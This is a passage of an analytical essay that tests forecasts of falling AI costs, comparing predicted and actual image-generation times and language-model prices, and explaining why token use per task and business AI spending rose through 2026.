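These are also throughput figures, averaged over 100 pictures. To keep the chip busy, StreamDiffusion processes several pictures in one batch, each at a different stage of denoising. With four steps, it finishes a picture every 27 milliseconds, but each picture takes four passes, or roughly 108 milliseconds. That suits a video stream, but someone who types a prompt and wants one picture has to wait the full 108 milliseconds.

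On throughput, Mostaque's forecast turned out too cautious. When it made pictures from text, StreamDiffusion needed 9.4 milliseconds each with one step and 26.3 with four, which is 38 a second even in the slower setting. Here are the tests together:

| Forecast | Implied time per picture | Outcome | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindcast from December 2022: halving every 38 days | 1.3 ms by late November 2023 | 207 ms, SDXL Turbo, one step | 160 |
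| Hindcast from December 2022: four steps at 18 ms | 72 ms, no date | 408 ms, SDXL Turbo, four steps (calculated) | 5.7 |
| Mostaque, February 2023: 25 pictures a second | 40 ms, no date | 207 ms, SDXL Turbo, one step | 5.2 |
| Mostaque, February 2023: 25 pictures a second | 40 ms, no date | 9.4 ms, StreamDiffusion, one step | 0.24 |

A forecast that generation time would stay at 0.9 seconds would have missed SDXL Turbo's time by a factor of 4.3, slightly less than Mostaque's forecast did. Between his December post and SDXL Turbo, a model more than three times as large, generation time halved about every five and a half months.

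### Waiting times and prices in 2026

Most people now use slower image generators, such as OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, gives the shortest wait as about six seconds, for Flare, the faster of its two models, at the low quality setting. That is about as long as Stable Diffusion took on the day it came out, 5.6 seconds. Measured against 25 pictures a second, six seconds per picture is an error factor of 150.

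Waits did fall during 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), from September, reports up to 50% less latency than April's Images 2.0. Images 2.6 is another 50% faster, which presumably means it takes two-thirds as long. Taken at face value, these figures mean the wait halved about every four months. But that rate comes from one company tuning a slow new product over half a year, so extrapolating it would repeat the December 2022 mistake. It would cut the wait from six seconds to about 14 milliseconds by late 2029.

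Prices have changed less, and in both directions. OpenAI's first GPT Image model for developers, *GPT Image 1*, cost $40 per million image tokens in April 2025, according to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, and its *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* is listed at $30 in 2026. At that rate, the price per token halves about every 40 months. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Images 2.0 Is a Real Leap With a Real Price Tag* reports that the price of a high-quality 1024-by-1024-pixel picture rose 59%, from $0.133 with GPT Image 1.5 to $0.211 with GPT Image 2, although larger pictures got cheaper.

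Quality labels can also change meaning between models. Segmind, which resells access to image generators, lists bills in its guide *GPT Image 2.5 API* that work out at about $0.066 for the same square image at "high" quality, less than a third of GPT Image 2's price. But the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found the two models equally expensive, in a post reprinted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026). The newer model has two settings above "high", so the word probably no longer means the same thing. A trend line through the price of a "high-quality image" would show a threefold fall that may be mostly relabelling.

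### Why the leading models did not follow the curve

Larger networks are the easiest cause to document. Mostaque expected image models to shrink, but within a year his own company's had grown from 860 million weights to 3.1 billion. He knew that Google's Parti model had 20 billion. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its image models, so we can only guess how much of the six seconds comes from size.

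Diffusion models do more arithmetic in every pass at higher resolution. SDXL Turbo's pictures had a quarter of a million pixels, and a 4K picture has 32 times as many. Resolution explains little about OpenAI's prices, however. Segmind found that a 4K picture costs only 1.9 times as much as the one-megapixel square, though it has 7.9 times the pixels, and recommends ordering the large one and shrinking it.

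A change of method probably matters more. GPT Image 1 is autoregressive: it writes a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. If GPT Image 2 had the same price as its successor, $30 per million tokens, its $0.211 picture used about 7,000 tokens. At an assumed 200 tokens a second, writing them one after another would take 35 seconds. The distillation that cut Stable Diffusion from 50 steps to four has no direct equivalent for an autoregressive model, which doesn't remove noise in steps that a student model could merge. OpenAI disclosed no further details of the design, and its newer models may combine several methods.

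GPT Image 2 plans a picture before drawing it, much as newer language models reason before they answer. PYMNTS reports that a complex picture with many elements takes minutes, so most of the wait for these requests may be spent on planning rather than drawing.

High demand may also lengthen the wait. People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's models, an average of more than 6,600 a second. A company with that much demand has a strong incentive to fill its chips with large batches, even if each customer waits longer.

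All these causes reflect companies' choice to use the savings for better pictures, and customers evidently accept the wait. In *AI Image Generation*, an October 2026 guide for developers, Ball advises them to treat generation as a "slow, failing job". Fast generation is still available. SDXL Turbo takes 207 milliseconds, which costs about a hundredth of a cent at $2 an hour for the chip. That is about 1/1,800 of the price of GPT Image 2's high-quality picture, though the SDXL Turbo figure covers only the chip and its picture is much worse. Home AI Bench, which times image models on home graphics cards, found in October 2026 that an eight-step version of MOSS-Image ran 4.5 times faster. Step distillation is thus still in everyday use, but with eight steps rather than one.

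The steady state that Mostaque predicted for around November 2024 hasn't arrived. OpenAI alone released three versions of its image model between April and November 2026, and the standard open model that he hoped everyone would build on never became dominant. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports tests by thirteen production professionals for Everypixel, a company that sells image tools. The testers found no overall winner, but they preferred GPT Image 2 for precise commercial work despite its slowness and used the faster FLUX.2 Klein for rough drafts.

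## Language models: the price of a fixed ability

The two best-known claims about the price of language models are that it falls tenfold a year, which is a halving every 3.6 months. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, a post for the venture capital firm a16z, measured the price of a given level of performance between 2021 and 2024. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Neither gave a price for a specific future date, so testing the rate means making hindcasts from it.

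Appenzeller was more cautious and said the future rate was very hard to predict. Prices had fallen for several independent reasons, and he was less sure about some of them, such as storing a model's weights in fewer bits. He expected prices to keep falling, but perhaps more slowly.

Altman's own example doesn't match his rule. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reprinted, he wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024, which would be a halving every 2.2 months. But according to Epoch AI's price records, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o cost $7.50 when it came out in May 2024, a fivefold fall. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI launched two months later at $0.26 and that scored a little below GPT-4 on general knowledge.

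Sam Altman made a stronger claim in July 2025. In *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, Lichtenberg (2025) quotes him telling a Federal Reserve conference that the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years, or more than 100,000-fold in total. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020, so at that rate its ability would have cost less than $0.0006 by mid-2025. The cheapest model on a large marketplace still cost $0.01 in March 2026. However, "unit of intelligence" has no agreed definition, and Altman may have meant something other than GPT-3's ability.

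### How to measure the price of an ability

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, defines the cost of an ability as the least spending needed for a model to reach a chosen score. A model that can't reach the score at any price has no defined cost, so a trend can start only when the first model reaches it. To estimate the trend, Epoch AI takes the models that reach the score, keeps only those that cost less than every earlier one, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their prices over time.

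GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's list of record-low prices for that score starts with GPT-4 itself at $37.50 in March 2023, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at $15, GPT-4o at $7.50, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18 in February 2025. The line fitted to those five prices falls about 16-fold a year.

Because the list keeps only record lows, the trend can never turn upward, even if the cheapest model goes off the market. Gundlach and colleagues found that some old models got more expensive when cheap hosts stopped offering them. They excluded those increases because they didn't come from a change in technology, but customers still have to pay them. Anand, who tracks prices for client projects, described a move from Gemini 2.0, which Google was retiring, to a newer model whose reasoning can't be turned off, which raised token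 use tenfold. He also found that the price of Google's Flash models rose from $0.075 per million input tokens in August 2024 to $1.50 in May 2026. Flash got much better over that time, but a customer who was happy with the 2024 version didn't benefit from the improvement.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

Epoch AI's rates of price decline range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. They come from six tests and rest on 36 distinct prices in total. The 900-fold rate appears to be for matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on PhD-level science questions, and is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 over those months, or just over 60-fold, and the 900-fold rate comes from extending that trend to a full year.

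The $0.12 model was Phi 4, the small Microsoft model, and its results show a weakness of the method. Phi 4 matched GPT-4o on the science questions and beat it on a set of maths problems. But it ranked below the older GPT-4 Turbo in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which is which. By Epoch AI's fitted prices, the price of matching GPT-4o's Arena score fell roughly 180-fold a year, a fifth of the rate for the science questions. Small models can learn to do well on a particular kind of test, and Epoch AI thinks that training with the tests in mind has become more common since 2024. For this reason, Epoch AI called its earlier trends less than ideal evidence in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), and put the fall in price at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

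The cost of reaching a given score also fell quickly on coding tests. WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes a program and improves it over five attempts. Matching GPT-4's June 2023 score cost about $0.60 a task with GPT-4 and $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model released a year and a half later. Across eleven score levels from 5% to 55%, the cost of reaching a given level halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025.

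That halving time depends on how the line is fitted, and small differences in it mean large differences in the yearly fall in cost. An ordinary regression treats all the scatter as error in the costs and gives 2.4 months, a 33-fold fall a year. Treating it all as error in the dates gives 1.7 months, or 146-fold, and dividing it between the two gives 2.0 months, or 65-fold. Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with only about a year of cost data, gave estimates from 1.0 to 2.4 months.

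Gundlach and colleagues got lower estimates with a larger sample. They had 138 prices for 93 models on the science questions alone, and fitted the price of a complete test run against the date and the score. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on science questions, 11.7-fold on competition maths and 4.7-fold on software repairs. The 90% interval for software repairs runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall because the estimate uses only 13 data points.

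They attribute the gap with Epoch AI partly to their larger sample and partly to counting the price of a whole run, including reasoning tokens. Epoch AI had excluded reasoning models. The period also matters, because their data begin in April 2024 and miss the first year after GPT-4.

Du found that the pace changed at about that time. He used a Chow test, which compares how well one trend line fits the whole series with how well separate lines fit the data before and after a candidate date. The strongest break in his 60 prices came on 1 May 2024, and a break that strong would arise by chance about once in 200 tries. Within three months, GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4's ability from $30 to $5 per million input tokens, the Chinese company DeepSeek entered at $0.14, and OpenAI responded with GPT-4o mini at $0.15. Du reads this as the point where competition replaced technology as the main driver.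 Only 16 of the prices date from before the break, so the earlier trend line is rough.

Estimates that cover all the models on sale show the slowest price declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 listed prices with an ability score estimated from 64 tests to calculate how the typical price of a given ability changed each month. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), halving every 16 months. The price fell in steps when cheap new models arrived. Half of the fall came in February 2025, which brought DeepSeek-R1, and September 2025, which brought the smallest versions of GPT-5. Between January and July 2026 the typical price didn't fall.

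Zhu also found that six of the nine tests he could examine showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Without those six, the models' ranking stayed almost the same, but the fall in price slowed to about 29% a year. A price trend depends on how much better one model is than another, and leaked questions distort those differences.

A forecaster who wants to know what the cheapest adequate model will cost should look at record-low prices, though studies of these overstate the decline when a cheap model does well only on the test. An index like Zhu's is better for forecasting the list prices typical customers will see, but such indexes include many models that nobody shopping on price would choose.

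### The starting date

The same two prices give different halving times depending on the start date. Appenzeller's best-known line runs from GPT-3 at $60 in November 2021 to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, at $0.06 in November 2024. Both models score at least 42% on MMLU. The price fell a thousandfold, or 9.97 halvings, in 36 months, which is one halving every 3.6 months.

But OpenAI already charged $60 in June 2020, when it launched GPT-3 for developers. Counting from then, the same fall took 53 months, so the price halved every 5.3 months on average and fell 4.8-fold a year instead of tenfold. Three-year forecasts based on the two rates differ by a factor of nine.

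Either starting date is defensible. Appenzeller chose the month when GPT-3 opened to the public, and before that hardly anyone could have bought a rival product. But the price had stayed the same for 27 months when OpenAI cut it to $20 in September 2022, and a forecaster who leaves out that flat stretch is assuming that there won't be another. Starting from the September 2022 price gives a halving every 3.1 months.

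A wrong start date can also make prices seem to fall faster than they did. GSFM's *Inference Cost Of AI Models With GPT-4 Level Of Intelligence Or Higher* (2026), a note from a fund manager, reports that the price of GPT-4-level ability fell from $60 to $0.05 per million tokens by January 2026, a 1,200-fold drop. The note dates GPT-4 to November 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo came out, which implies that the price halved every 2.5 months. GPT-4 launched in March 2023, and counting from then, the price halved every 3.3 months.

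### The trend carried into 2026

If the price of GPT-3's ability had kept falling tenfold every year from $0.06 in November 2024, it would have been $0.0028 in March 2026. That month, Du recorded the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. The cheapest were two from the company Liquid at $0.01, so the error factor is 3.6. The slower rate that counts from June 2020 gives a forecast of $0.0074 and an error factor of 1.4.

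The $0.01 models are presumably at least as good as GPT-3, which is now a low standard (Llama 3.2 3B scored 64% on MMLU against GPT-3's 44%). A forecast of no change in price would have been six times too high, so even the fast extrapolation did better on this test. The actual halving time was 6.2 months.

The tenfold line gives a price of $0.0005 for December 2026. If the $0.01 models are still the cheapest then, the error will have grown to a factor of 20, or 4.4 at the slower rate. The large companies' models all cost far more than $0.01. Google's cheapest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, went on sale in July 2026 at $0.30 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Forkast (2026) reports that Meta charges about $0.10 for Muse Spark 1.3 if the customer agrees to share data. Both models can do far more than GPT-3, but a customer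 who needs only GPT-3's ability still pays the full price.

The tenfold yearly rate can look more accurate at GPT-4's level. Appenzeller found that the price of models scoring 83% on MMLU fell 62-fold between March 2023 and November 2024. He averaged input and output prices, so GPT-4 started at $45 per million tokens and the cheapest match in late 2024 must have cost about $0.73. If that price then fell tenfold a year, it would reach about $0.05 fourteen months later, which matches GSFM's figure for January 2026.

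The $0.73 price may not have been the lowest, because Appenzeller searched only OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama models. By December 2024, Phi 4 already beat GPT-4's science score for $0.12. At the tenfold rate, the price would have fallen from there to $0.01 by January 2026, a fifth of GSFM's figure. If Phi 4 counts as equal to GPT-4, most of the fall that made the forecast look perfect had happened before the forecast began.

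Epoch AI's faster rates can't have held, whichever models one accepts. If Phi 4's price had fallen 40-fold a year, it would have reached $0.0012 by March 2026, but no listed model cost less than $0.01.

Zhu's data can test Altman's rule from almost the month Altman published it, because Zhu also tracked the lowest listed price among models above a fixed level of ability. The rule, a tenfold fall each year, implies a 32-fold fall from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of the cheapest model above the January 2025 median only halved. For the top quarter, the price fell 3.5-fold, although that estimate is shaky, and the most favourable version of it is about ninefold.

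| Hindcast | Rate used | Forecast | Outcome | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's ability, from $0.06 in November 2024 | Halving every 3.6 months | $0.0028, March 2026 | $0.01 | 3.6 |
| The same, counting the past fall from June 2020 | 5.3 months | $0.0074, March 2026 | $0.01 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4's ability, from Appenzeller's $0.73 in November 2024 | 3.6 months | $0.05, January 2026 | $0.05 | 1.0 |
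| GPT-4's ability, from Phi 4's $0.12 in December 2024 | 3.6 months | $0.01, January 2026 | $0.05 | 5 |
| GPT-4's science score, from the same $0.12 | 2.3 months | $0.0012, March 2026 | At least $0.01 | At least 8 |
| Median ability of January 2025 | 3.6 months | 32-fold fall by July 2026 | 2-fold | 16 |
| Top-quarter ability of January 2025 | 3.6 months | 32-fold fall by July 2026 | 3.5-fold | 9 |

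For both of Zhu's groups, a forecast of no change would have come closer than Altman's rule.

### What made prices fall

Appenzeller listed six causes of the price decline: better chips, weights stored in fewer bits, more efficient software, smaller models, better training after the main training run, and competition from open models. Gundlach and colleagues used three broader categories (chips, algorithms and margins) and estimated how much each contributed.

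They started from open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Several companies sell access to the same open model, so its price shouldn't stay far above the cost of the chips. If prices of all models fall faster than prices of open ones, the difference is probably shrinking profit margins. Dividing the open-model rate by the yearly improvement in what a dollar buys in computing, which they took to be about 1.4-fold, leaves the share of better algorithms. The three yearly factors multiply to give the total:

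| Cause | Science questions | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Smaller margins | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The estimated effect of algorithms is similar in the two tests, but the effect of margins differs, which explains nearly all of the difference between a fivefold and a twelvefold yearly fall in price. If the margin effect ended, both rates would drop to a little under fivefold a year. The intervals are wide, and for science questions the 90% interval for the open-model rate runs from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold.

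Du got a very different split. Cheaper chips contributed almost nothing, and a residual that he credits to software and model design explained all of the fall in prices. That residual is whatever remained after he subtracted the causes he had measured, and because he worked from prices, it also includes any cut in profit margins. Crediting it to software and model design therefore fits poorly with his finding that competition took over in May 2024.

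"Algorithms" covers two kinds of saving, using fewer weights for each token and running each weight at lower cost, which an earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, from the summer of 2025, separates. Halving the weights roughly halves the cost, because the chip has half as much data to read and half as much arithmetic to do. Llama 3.2 3B has 3 billion weights, 58 times fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion, which accounts for almost six of the ten halvings in Appenzeller's thousandfold fall. The other four, a factor of 17, come from everything else, including chips and margins.

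Developers can get the same ability from a smaller model by training it on far more text than researchers once thought worthwhile, or by distillation. They can also build a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, which cuts the arithmetic about 18-fold.

These causes differ in whether they can happen again:

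- **Chips** keep improving with each generation, though customers benefit only if rents follow.
- **Fewer bits per weight** can't go on for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves about fourfold, which is two halvings, and only two more separate 4 bits from 1.
- **Better software** brings new gains as engineers find new methods, but a provider can adopt each method only once. Examples include storing the conversation so far more compactly, and letting a small model draft text that the large one only checks.
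- **Smaller models** can recur at every new level of ability, since each new frontier model starts out large and expensive. At any one level they end when the model becomes too small to do the job.
- **Margins** stop falling at the competitive price, as Gundlach and colleagues pointed out, and can rise again.

The last of these has been the most visible in 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, launched in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du takes this 27-fold gap as proof that o1's price reflected market power, arguing that nobody could sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. By Anand's count, the price of OpenAI's main models then went back up, from $1.25 with GPT-5 to $5 with GPT-5.5. Tunguz (2026) saw the same reversal and suggested in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that OpenAI had sold its best model below cost for a while.

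Prices changed direction again that summer. Forkast reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in late July, equivalent to more than two halvings in a day. Google is selling Gemini 3.8 Flash at half price until the end of 2026, so a trend line that ends in December will include the discount but one that ends in January won't.

### The floor under old abilities

Several findings suggest that the price of an old ability eventually stops falling. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, prices fell 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of science scores and 31-fold a year for the highest. Du found that the quality per dollar of the best-value model rose about fourfold during 2024 but did not change between late 2024 and late 2025. His quality scores run only from 35 to 95 while prices range over a factor of 15,000, so the best-value model is in practice the cheapest one, and the lack of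 change means that the lowest price stayed the same.

A rough calculation shows why the price would have a floor. By Erdil's formula, a fully occupied H100 that rents for $2 an hour can produce a million tokens from a model with 1 billion weights for about a tenth of a cent. The $0.0028 that the tenfold rate implied for March 2026 would cover the chip rental for a model with 2.5 billion weights, with nothing left for idle chips, networking or billing. The $0.0005 implied for December 2026 would cover a model with less than half a billion. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic lower this floor several-fold, but the tenfold rate requires another tenfold reduction every year.

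Sellers also have little reason to compete on price when prices are this low. Appenzeller calculated that, at $0.06 per million tokens, processing every word a talkative person speaks in a year would cost about $2. Few customers would switch suppliers to save $1 a year.

According to Epoch AI, heavily distilled models tend to be brittle. It expects that below some size, a model can't act competently as a general agent, however well its developers distil it. It also suspects that some of the measured decline in price comes from such models doing better on tests than in real work.

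The usual reply is that the floor applies to abilities few people still want to buy, and that prices keep falling for more advanced ones. Good recent evidence supports this. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling 13-fold a year, based on the cost of whole tasks. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a reading list for company founders, reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol that month as nearly equal to its GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5, released in October, costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5.

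There is always some level of ability at which prices are falling quickly, but that doesn't justify the extrapolation, because a fall at one level can't be added to a later fall at another. Someone who in 2024 found a model good enough to sort customer emails gets no benefit when the price of GPT-6's ability drops fivefold.

The trend at a new score also starts from the price of the first model to reach it, which usually includes a premium because that model has no competitors. The first rival then brings a steep fall, as DeepSeek-R1 did after o1. Prices measured over the first year of each new ability will therefore seem to fall tenfold a year or more, even if each of them levels off afterwards. Zhu's flat first half of 2026 is harder to reconcile with the reply, because his index covers every level of ability on sale, although it ends just before the summer's price cuts.

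In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) adjusted OpenRouter prices for ability, using data up to October 2026. They found that prices fell about 70% a year, halving every seven months, which is roughly twice as long as Appenzeller's and Altman's rate implies. Like Zhu, they found that the decline came from new models. Companies that keep their weights private changed a model's price in fewer than one month in twenty, so a customer who stays with the same model sees almost none of the decline.

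## Language models: the cost of a finished task

A finance department that budgeted only from a tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given ability would have expected its AI bill to shrink. The boldest claim about falling prices came from Sam Altman, who wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was well within reach. The head of the US Atomic Energy Commission had used the same phrase about electricity in 1954. Appenzeller had made a similar point to investors in November 2024 with his estimate of $2 a year for a talkative person's words. Neither man forecast anyone's total spending, and Altman had written in February 2025 that lower prices lead to much more use.

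That expectation leaves out two of the three factors in a bill:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

The tenfold rule covers only the first factor, and only for a customer who keeps buying the same ability.

Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks what businesses buy with them, publishes data on its customers' AI use. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that these customers' token use grew 85-fold between January 2025 and November 2026, while their spending on tokens grew 29-fold. These figures imply that the average price per token fell to 34% of its starting level, although the price series that Tunguz plots ends at 46%. Some of the growth may come from firms that joined Ramp during that period.

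### Why a task takes more tokens

Reasoning tokens are one cause. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, tried to measure how much of reasoning models' advantage comes from writing these extra tokens. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the older model he assumed Anthropic had built it from. He first estimated how much better the new model did with the same number of tokens. The rest of the gain came from letting it write more, up to 30 times as much on the first test below.

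| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| PhD-level science questions | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Harder competition maths (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Using 30 times as many tokens costs 30 times as much every time the model runs. Ord compared only two models, both from one company, so the exact shares may not hold for others.

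At first, reasoning models also cost more per token. Du found that within two quarters of DeepSeek-R1's release, their price per token fell from 83 times the price of an ordinary model to about half the price of one. Competition removed the surcharge, but reasoning models still use more tokens. At half the price per token, an answer 30 times as long costs 15 times as much.

Agents use even more tokens, because they reread their own history. An agent works in a loop: it opens a file or runs a program, looks at the result, and decides what to do next. The model keeps no memory between rounds, so the software sends it the whole history each time. If each of n rounds adds k tokens, the model reads

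k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens in total. Ten rounds of 2,000 tokens come to 110,000 tokens read. Fifty rounds come to 2.55 million, or 23 times as many tokens for five times as many rounds.

Providers reduce this cost by caching, or storing the processed history so that the chip doesn't have to work through it again. Tunguz notes that cached tokens cost up to 90% less. Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and the agent gets the full discount on everything it rereads. Leaving aside the cost of output, the ten-round job costs about 9 cents, or $0.79 per million tokens, and the fifty-round job costs $1.04, or $0.41 per million. A customer who moves from the ten-round job to the fifty-round one pays about half as much per token and 12 times as much per task, with no change in the price list.

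This happened on a large scale in 2026. Chris Clark, the chief operating officer of OpenRouter, told Phillips for *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) that caching in agent work was one cause of falling average prices.

### Better models and more work for them

Customers also moved to more expensive models, which raised the first factor. Tunguz's earlier post *There's not enough AI* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the output price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. The gap per task can be wider. GTMnow's *The Token Price Collapse (And Why AI Costs Still Increase)* cites Artificial Analysis measurements showing that an average test task cost $0.03 on DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 on Fable 5. If prices fell tenfold a year, a customer who made that switch would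 need about two years to get back to the old cost per task.

The total amount of work grew as well. a16z's *Jevons or Bust* reports that Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025, 50 times as many as a year earlier, and 1.3 quadrillion by that November. Use had doubled about every two months until May and then took roughly four months to double, so extrapolating the earlier growth would also have overestimated demand. Like most published counts, Google's doesn't distinguish between longer tasks and a larger number of tasks.

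People still seem to start most of these tasks. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that businesses' token use holds steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. If agents were working around the clock without direction, weekend use would be higher and rising.

### Ord and Denain on whether the extra cost lasts

Ord thinks that customers will go on paying for this extra computation. His preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, first posted in October 2025, starts from two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Both plot scores on a maths test, one against the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for reaching right answers, and the other against the computing power spent on answering. Using 100 times as much computing power for answering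 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the reinforcement learning line is half as steep, matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in answering takes a 10,000-fold (100 × 100) increase in reinforcement learning.

Companies could afford huge increases in reinforcement learning because they started with very little of it. Ord expects such increases to become unaffordable soon, after which most further gains will need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for reasoning on every question.

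In a reply on 16 February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often need more steps and that the cost of those steps recurs, but doubted that the cost stays high. His main example was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, set to reason at length, used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December GPT-5.2, set to reason briefly, matched that score with about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell to about a third in eight months.

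The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold from o4-mini to GPT-5.2, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much, even though the finished test cost less. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, describes a similar pattern, in which "the priciest tokens do the cheapest work".

A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to a 5.2-fold fall per year, or a halving every five months. That is at the slow end of the 5-fold to 10-fold yearly range that Denain gave as the general trend. He illustrated the trend with a hypothetical job that the first capable AI does for $50,000. The job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the fast end of the range, or $10,000 and then $2,000 at the slow end.

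Denain also questioned the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the charts had few points from which to estimate a slope, and better training methods can make the slope steeper. He pointed to one study in which a newer method's curve was more than twice as steep as a standard one's, though the study used much less computing power than o1 did. If OpenAI's methods had improved that much, using 100 times as much computing power for training would improve results as much as using 100 times as much for answering.

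Ord and Denain are largely describing different customers. A customer satisfied with o4-mini's score on FrontierMath can wait and pay less, while one who always wants the best available result pays the launch price again with every new model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running those models on tests has been rising. Zhu looked for a fall in the price of a completed task across the market and couldn't establish one. His result is weak evidence against Denain, because it uses token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier used to estimate a 13-fold yearly fall.

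In his December 2025 follow-up, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of AI agents was rising exponentially, where an hour means an hour of the human work an agent replaces. He used a chart from METR, which rates models by time horizon, meaning the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person takes. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its time horizon of an hour and a half.

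He also warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. His method probably also overstates the costs. A model's time horizon depends partly on its successes with tasks longer than that horizon, so the budget has to cover those expensive tasks. Dividing that budget by the shorter horizon gives a higher hourly cost than that of a typical task of that length.

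Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds a distinction that Ord's argument needs. If an agent does a job that would take a person eight hours instead of one, and uses eight times as many tokens, the bill rises eightfold but stays the same fraction of the human cost. Companies can sustain that, but they can't keep spending a larger and larger fraction of the human cost on the same job, because eventually the person is cheaper. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, though it illustrated the distinction with invented data.

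### What businesses paid in 2026

The price businesses paid per token rose early in the year. Ramp's index of the effective price, which divides spending by tokens, peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March. A similar index from Silicon Data, covering more than 400 models, reached $2.07 in late May. The Silicon Data index tracks the average price per million tokens, and it had doubled since late 2025, which Fortune (2026) reported in June as a doubling of spending on language models. List prices for any given ability were falling over the same months, so customers were probably choosing better and more expensive models.

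Some companies were using more tokens on purpose. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, describes a spring trend called "tokenmaxxing", in which company dashboards ranked employees by token use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. AI Beat's news digest *Cheaper Per Token, More Expensive Overall* reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI coding budget in four months. Subscriptions hid some of the cost. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that the use included in a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at metered prices.

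Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* (2026) reports a median bill of $2,246 and an average of $140,842. The average is about 63 times the median, so totals mostly reflect a few very heavy users.

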